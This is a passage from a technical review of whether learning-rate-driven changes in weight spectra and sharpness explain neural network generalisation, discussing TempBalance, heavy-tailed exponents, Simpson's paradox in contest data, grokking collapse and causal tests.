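η stayed constant throughout each of these runs, so they don't show that the early learning rate has a lasting effect. In a further experiment, Jastrzębski and colleagues divided η by 10 after epoch 100 and found that the ranking of the runs by maximum sharpness and by maximum covariance eigenvalue did not change. But both quantities usually peaked early, at around 60% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the ranking could stay the same even if the later cut in η erased the difference between the runs.

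Other evidence suggests that sharpness soon stops depending on its earlier values. Gilmer and colleagues used an initialization method called MetaInit to start a network in a very flat region, but its sharpness soon rose to about 2/η. A lasting effect on the weights is more plausible, particularly because lowering η slows their turnover. In the AdamW example, cutting η tenfold makes old weights take ten times as long to fade, about 330,000 steps. Structure formed at a high learning rate could therefore survive a long period at a low one.

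A clearer test would be to train several runs with different early learning rates but the same later rate, then compare their spectra at equal training loss long after the switch. This could also help explain why a large initial learning rate often improves generalisation, an effect for which Jastrzębski and colleagues cite Li, Wei and Ma.

#### Decay within ten steps

Kothapalli and colleagues tested much faster decay in their two-layer network. They trained it for ten full-batch Adam steps and multiplied η by a constant c after each one. The loss curves were stable for c = 0.2 and 0.4 but relatively unstable in the early steps for 0.6 and 0.8. When they also rescaled W to a fixed Frobenius norm after every step, c affected whether the outlier remained and how far the bulk stretched towards a heavy tail.

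The schedules also differ in how far they can move the weights. Starting from η = 1, the ten learning rates add up to 1.25 for c = 0.2, 4.5 for c = 0.8 and 10 without decay. With c = 0.2, only the first three rates exceed about 0.011, the value at which a first Adam step creates an outlier. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of when the large steps occur from the effect of how many there are. Reversing the order of the ten rates would keep their sum fixed and change only the timing.

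### A learning rate for each layer

The methods so far measure the spectrum after choosing η. TempBalance, which Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, instead uses the weight spectrum to choose η for each layer. It repeats the following steps in every epoch:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW for every layer.
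2. Fit a tail exponent αᵢ to each layer i with the Hill estimator, using the median eigenvalue as the cutoff.
3. Find the smallest and largest exponents, α_min and α_max.
4. Set the learning rate of layer i to

η [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)(αᵢ − α_min)/(α_max − α_min)].

Here η is the global learning rate, which can follow its own schedule, and s₁ and s₂ limit how far a layer's learning rate can depart from it. With η = 0.1, s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 1.5, layers with exponents 2, 3 and 4 get learning rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Zhou and colleagues regard layers with relatively heavy tails as overtrained, so they lower the learning rate for those layers and raise it for layers with lighter tails. They fixed the cutoff at the median because searching for the best one made training unstable.

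Zhou and colleagues report that TempBalance gave higher test accuracy than ordinary SGD for residual and VGG networks on four image datasets. It also did better in most cases than penalizing each layer's largest singular value, and combining the two methods improved accuracy further. On CIFAR-100, TempBalance outperformed several other carefully tuned optimizers and schedules, each run with five random seeds.

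The formula uses only the relative positions of the exponents, so multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the learning rates. This makes the method less sensitive to how one estimates α, but it can magnify unimportant differences. For example, if all the exponents lie between 2.99 and 3.01, the layers still receive the full range of learning rates.

The exponents also depend on the shape of the matrix. With the cutoff at the median, the Hill formula gives about 2.1 for a large square random matrix and 2.45 for the untrained 1500 by 1000 matrix. TempBalance would therefore give the 1500 by 1000 matrix a higher learning rate, even though neither matrix has been trained. The heavy tails that Kothapalli and colleagues saw after only ten steps also complicate the idea that a heavy tail means overtraining.

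*AlphaDecay* (2025) applies the same theory to weight decay, giving each module of a language model its own coefficient. It reports consistent improvements across several pre-training scales. It leaves two topics for future work: mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and interactions with other regularisation methods.

The gains suggest that tail exponents are useful for deciding which layers to adjust. Zhou and colleagues found that the tail exponent worked better than the other layer measurements they tried, including the largest singular value. Neither result shows that changing the tail causes the improvement in accuracy, because a layer's learning rate also affects its gradient noise, its sharpness and how far its weights move. One control would be to assign the same set of learning rates to the layers at random. If accuracy improved just as much,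 the benefit would come from varying the rates and not from matching them to the spectra.

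## Whether spectral changes explain generalisation

Suppose a higher learning rate η gives a network a heavier-tailed weight spectrum and a lower test error. The claim that the spectral change explains the improvement rests on three premises:

1. Hyperparameters such as η change the spectrum.
2. The spectrum predicts test error.
3. The spectral change helps cause the lower test error, and is not just a by-product of whatever does.

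Experiments that vary the learning rate, batch size and optimizer have established that these hyperparameters change the spectrum. A spectral measure can predict test error well without affecting it, so prediction and causation need separate evidence.

### Ranking finished networks without test data

In Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, training builds correlations into the weights, and these correlations make the spectrum's tail heavier. A smaller tail exponent α should therefore indicate a better network, as long as α stays above about 2. If so, people could compare downloaded networks without test data.

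In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) studied image classifiers that other people had trained on ImageNet. For each model, they multiplied each layer's exponent α by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue and averaged over layers. They compared the ranking by this weighted exponent with the ranking by test accuracy using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Lower weighted exponents went with higher accuracy in all four series of models.

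| Series | Networks | Size of τ, weighted exponent | Size of τ, largest eigenvalue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A perfect ranking of four networks is weak evidence, since a random order would be correct one time in 24. The networks in a series differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones are generally more accurate, so the number of layers alone would rank them well. High correlations within a series don't show that α predicts the effect of changing the learning rate η in a single network.

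Martin and colleagues also examined more than 400 image networks, but their summary of these covers only 108. It leaves out architectures with fewer than five networks and those where the measure was not positively correlated with test error. The second exclusion removes cases where the measure failed, so the averages overstate how well it works.

The plain exponent α, without the weighting, was a better indicator of a badly trained network. GPT and GPT2-small are language models with the same architecture, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better text. The weighted exponent, which should be lower for the better model, was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. The plain exponent ranked them correctly, reaching 12 in some of GPT's layers but never exceeding 6 in GPT2-small's. Among the larger GPT-2 models, however, the average α hardly changed with size, at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 for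 the medium, large and extra-large versions.

Weight statistics other than tail exponents also predict accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports that simple statistics of the weights can rank convolutional networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98. Those predictors had to be trained on networks of known accuracy, whereas α needs no such training. Still, if simple statistics predict accuracy this well, the success of α is not strong evidence that the tail has a special role.

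### When a trend reverses between groups

Entrants in a 2020 contest had to predict how well image classifiers would generalise. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed the contest's networks, 96 trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 on photographs of house numbers. They grouped the networks by depth. Within each group, the networks differed mainly in batch size, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), but not in η.

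In every group, test accuracy tended to fall as α rose, as the theory predicts. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled all the house-number networks, accuracy tended to rise with α. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

The following invented numbers show how this can happen when η varies.

| Depth | Learning rate | α | Test accuracy |
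|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | high | 2.5 | 84% |
| 5 layers | medium | 3.0 | 82% |
| 5 layers | low | 3.5 | 80% |
| 20 layers | high | 4.0 | 94% |
| 20 layers | medium | 4.5 | 92% |
| 20 layers | low | 5.0 | 90% |

At each depth, the correlation between α and accuracy is −1. Across all six networks it is +0.69, because the deeper networks have both larger exponents and higher accuracy. Picking the η with the smallest α would therefore work well for the 20-layer network, but using the smallest α to choose between the two depths would be a mistake.

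In the real contest, networks with larger top eigenvalues tended to be more accurate within groups of equal depth, although classical bounds on generalisation suggest that smaller norms are better. The expected trend appeared only when Martin and Mahoney pooled the house-number networks. The table shows Kendall's τ between each measure and test accuracy, averaged over the groups. The theory behind each measure predicts a negative value.

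| Measure | CIFAR-10, within groups | House numbers, within groups | House numbers, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent α | −0.41 | −0.63 | wrong direction |
| Log of largest eigenvalue | +0.61 | +0.36 | expected direction |
| Weighted exponent | +0.11 | −0.53 | expected direction |

A τ of −0.41 means that the network with the smaller α was more accurate in about 70% of pairs. Martin and Mahoney recommend the weighted exponent because it avoids the reversal. On CIFAR-10, though, the weighted exponent lost almost all of the information that α had within groups. It is therefore a poor guide to training hyperparameters there, even though it can rank architectures.

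### Translation models at eight learning rates

The contest networks shared a learning rate, so comparing them could not show whether the spectrum predicts test performance as η changes. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) tested this on 360 Transformers they trained to translate German into English. They varied η over eight values, along with the width, depth and amount of training data, and compared 28 measures with translation quality.

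Measures of the spectrum's shape, such as α, did well when only η varied. Measures of its scale, such as norms, were better at predicting the gap between training and test performance. A model with a smaller gap can still make more mistakes on new data. For example, a model with 20% training error and 24% test error has a gap of 4 points, while one with 5% and 15% has a gap of 10.

The measure with the highest median correlation during training came from fitting an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, so the success of shape measures is not evidence for a power law. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on a power-law fit when α is above about 4, because the spectrum then often has no straight section on a log-log plot.

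Adding models trained at two very large learning rates reversed the overall trend. These models translated badly but had spectra that the theory would associate with good models. This result resembles the limited useful range of η that Kothapalli and colleagues found for Adam.

Yang and colleagues reply that the theory is meant for well-tuned models. When they kept only the best-tuned model for each amount of training data, better translation went with heavier tails. But they needed the translation scores to identify those models, and a person choosing η does not yet know which models are well tuned. The amount of training data also varied across the models compared, and more data could independently improve the translations and change the spectrum.

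The results for pretrained models were weaker. Among 51 Transformers from public collections, shape measures mostly did better than scale measures, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation. In a series of 24 small BERT models, one shape measure correctly favoured wider models but wrongly favoured shallower ones.

### Sharpness and test error

Many researchers have proposed that networks with low sharpness generalise better. Larger learning rates often lower the sharpness, and under squared loss they also lower the largest NTK eigenvalue. If the proposal is right, the kernel's spectrum would connect η to test error.

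Ordinary sharpness is a flawed predictor of generalisation because it can change when the network's function does not. For a model with output uv, label 1 and loss ½(uv − 1)², the sharpness is 2 at u = v = 1 but 100.01 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the output is 1 at both points. Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by limiting the change in each weight in proportion to the weight's size. At either point, changing u and v by up to 10% raises the loss to at most about 0.022.

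Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in larger models.

| Networks | Relation to test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision Transformers trained on ImageNet | close to zero, or flatter models worse |
| 72 classifiers based on CLIP, an image model pretrained with captions | no useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter models worse on unusual images |
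| 50 BERT models that differ only in random seed | rank correlation of at most 0.04 |

The learning rate is a plausible explanation for the CLIP results. Fine-tuning at a large η led to flatter solutions, as it usually does, but also to higher test error. It also changed the pretrained features more, and those features were what helped on unusual images such as sketches.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 to check whether large models and datasets were the problem. They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%. Among residual networks with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), lower sharpness was associated with lower test error. Across all residual networks, the rank correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the outputs. For the Transformers, even networks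 with the same augmentation showed no strong positive relation.

Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with test error. Within each augmentation group, networks of both architectures had lower adaptive sharpness when trained with a larger η. An earlier study that varied η on small residual networks could have found that sharpness predicts test error only because larger learning rates lowered test error. Varying batch size, momentum and weight decay as well may not provide independent evidence, since Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that all of them also change the amount of gradient noise.

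Two reasonable definitions of sharpness can rank the same solutions differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model whose i-th coefficient is βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. For uncorrelated inputs and a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness at zero loss is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have a sum of 2 and a maximum of 0.5. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which solution generalises better depends on whether the true coefficients are sparse.

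Earlier studies found strong correlations between sharpness and generalisation on small image datasets, and the two also correlate within groups of residual networks. These results support using sharpness to compare similar networks on a task where it is already known to work, but they do not support a general rule that flatter networks generalise better.

### Spectral signs of overfitting

Grokking is an improvement in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1000 handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking.

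| Tail exponent α | Before grokking (10⁵ steps) | Best test accuracy (10⁶ steps) | After collapse (10⁷ steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The tail kept getting heavier as test accuracy rose and then fell, so a heavier tail went with better generalisation only up to a point. Prakash and Martin interpret α below 2 as a sign of overfitting, as the theory predicts. At peak accuracy α averaged 2.9, which does not single out 2 as the ideal value. However, α did distinguish the collapsed network from the one before grokking, even though both had perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Weight norms, activation sparsity and two other measures gave no clear sign of the collapse.

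The second warning sign comes from shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, which should leave only a Marchenko-Pastur bulk. Prakash and Martin call any eigenvalue that remains far beyond the bulk's edge a correlation trap. Despite the name, such an eigenvalue must come from the values of the weights, such as a few extremely large weights or an average far from zero, rather than from their arrangement, which shuffling destroys. Traps became numerous as test accuracy collapsed.

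Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, also studied a small Transformer trained on modular addition. Its test accuracy collapsed and traps appeared, as before, but α rose above 2 instead of falling below it. They attribute this difference to the model overfitting from the start, with a power law across its entire spectrum that makes α hard to fit. They now treat traps as the main signal and α as secondary.

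If both a rise and a fall in α can indicate a collapse, α is harder to use as a warning unless the type of model is already known. The evidence for traps is more consistent, but it comes from two small networks. Charles Martin co-wrote both grokking studies and the studies of pretrained, contest and translation models described above. He also develops WeightWatcher, the software used for most of their fits, so tests by independent groups would be especially valuable.

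### Changing the spectrum without changing the learning rate

An experiment could test whether the spectrum affects generalisation by changing the spectrum while keeping η fixed, or by changing η while keeping the spectrum fixed. Once a network is trained, simple algebra can change the eigenvalues without changing the test error.

A network's weight spectrum can become heavy-tailed without changing its test error. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the incoming weights of hidden unit i by a positive number cᵢ and dividing its output weight by cᵢ leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c. If the probability that cᵢ² exceeds t is 1/t for every t above 1, this rescaling gives a Gaussian weight matrix a heavy tail with α of about 2, because its largest eigenvalues become roughly proportional to the largest cᵢ².

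Conversely, multiplying W on the input side by a random rotation preserves every singular value but destroys the predictions, because the hidden units then respond to the wrong input directions. Training can also produce an outlier that has no overlap with the target direction β, as in the one-step theory of Ba and colleagues for the target |β·x|. The kernel error bound based on yᵀK⁻¹y likewise depends on both the eigenvalues and how the labels align with the eigenvectors.

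A defender can fairly reply that the theory concerns weights produced by training, not weights edited afterwards. But this makes the spectrum a marker of what the network has learned, not the reason it generalises. Martin and Mahoney suggest that training extracts correlations from the data and that a smaller α reflects those correlations, but they add that a causal explanation would need evidence beyond their contest data.

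The spectrum could still matter during training, since the weights at one step affect the gradients at the next. The counterexamples from Wang and colleagues show that a heavy tail in the weight spectrum is not sufficient for good generalisation. Wang and colleagues state that their experiments rule out a causal relationship, but this is too strong, because a heavy tail could contribute without being sufficient. Kothapalli and colleagues consider it unclear whether heavy tails are necessary. The AdaGrad network with a heavy tail and the Adam network with a single outlier had nearly equal test errors, which suggests that heavy tails are not necessary, at least for a simple teacher.

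Few training experiments have come close to isolating the spectrum:

- TempBalance uses α to assign learning rates to layers and improves accuracy, but it changes η and the spectrum together.
- Weight decay reduced both the traps and the loss of test accuracy in Prakash and Martin's digit network. It also limits the size of the weights, so the traps may be a symptom of whatever caused the collapse. Removing the traps from a collapsed network and measuring its test accuracy again would be a more direct test.
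- Fan and colleagues obtained almost the same final loss at several combinations of η and weight decay that should give spectra of different scales. This is evidence against scale as a cause, but not against shape.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) intervenes on sharpness more directly. It changes the training objective to favour weights whose loss stays low under small perturbations, and it often improves test accuracy at an unchanged η. This is the best argument that curvature has a causal role. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAM's success depended on measuring sharpness on small subsets of the training data, so the improvement may not come from a lower top eigenvalue of the full-batch Hessian. Their CIFAR-10 comparison also included networks trained with SAM, and sharpness still did not predict test error across the whole set.

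Jiang, Cohen and Li tested an earlier step in the causal chain by removing only the sharpness penalty from the averaged flow. Their result supports a causal effect of curvature on the kernel's alignment with the training labels, but not on test error.
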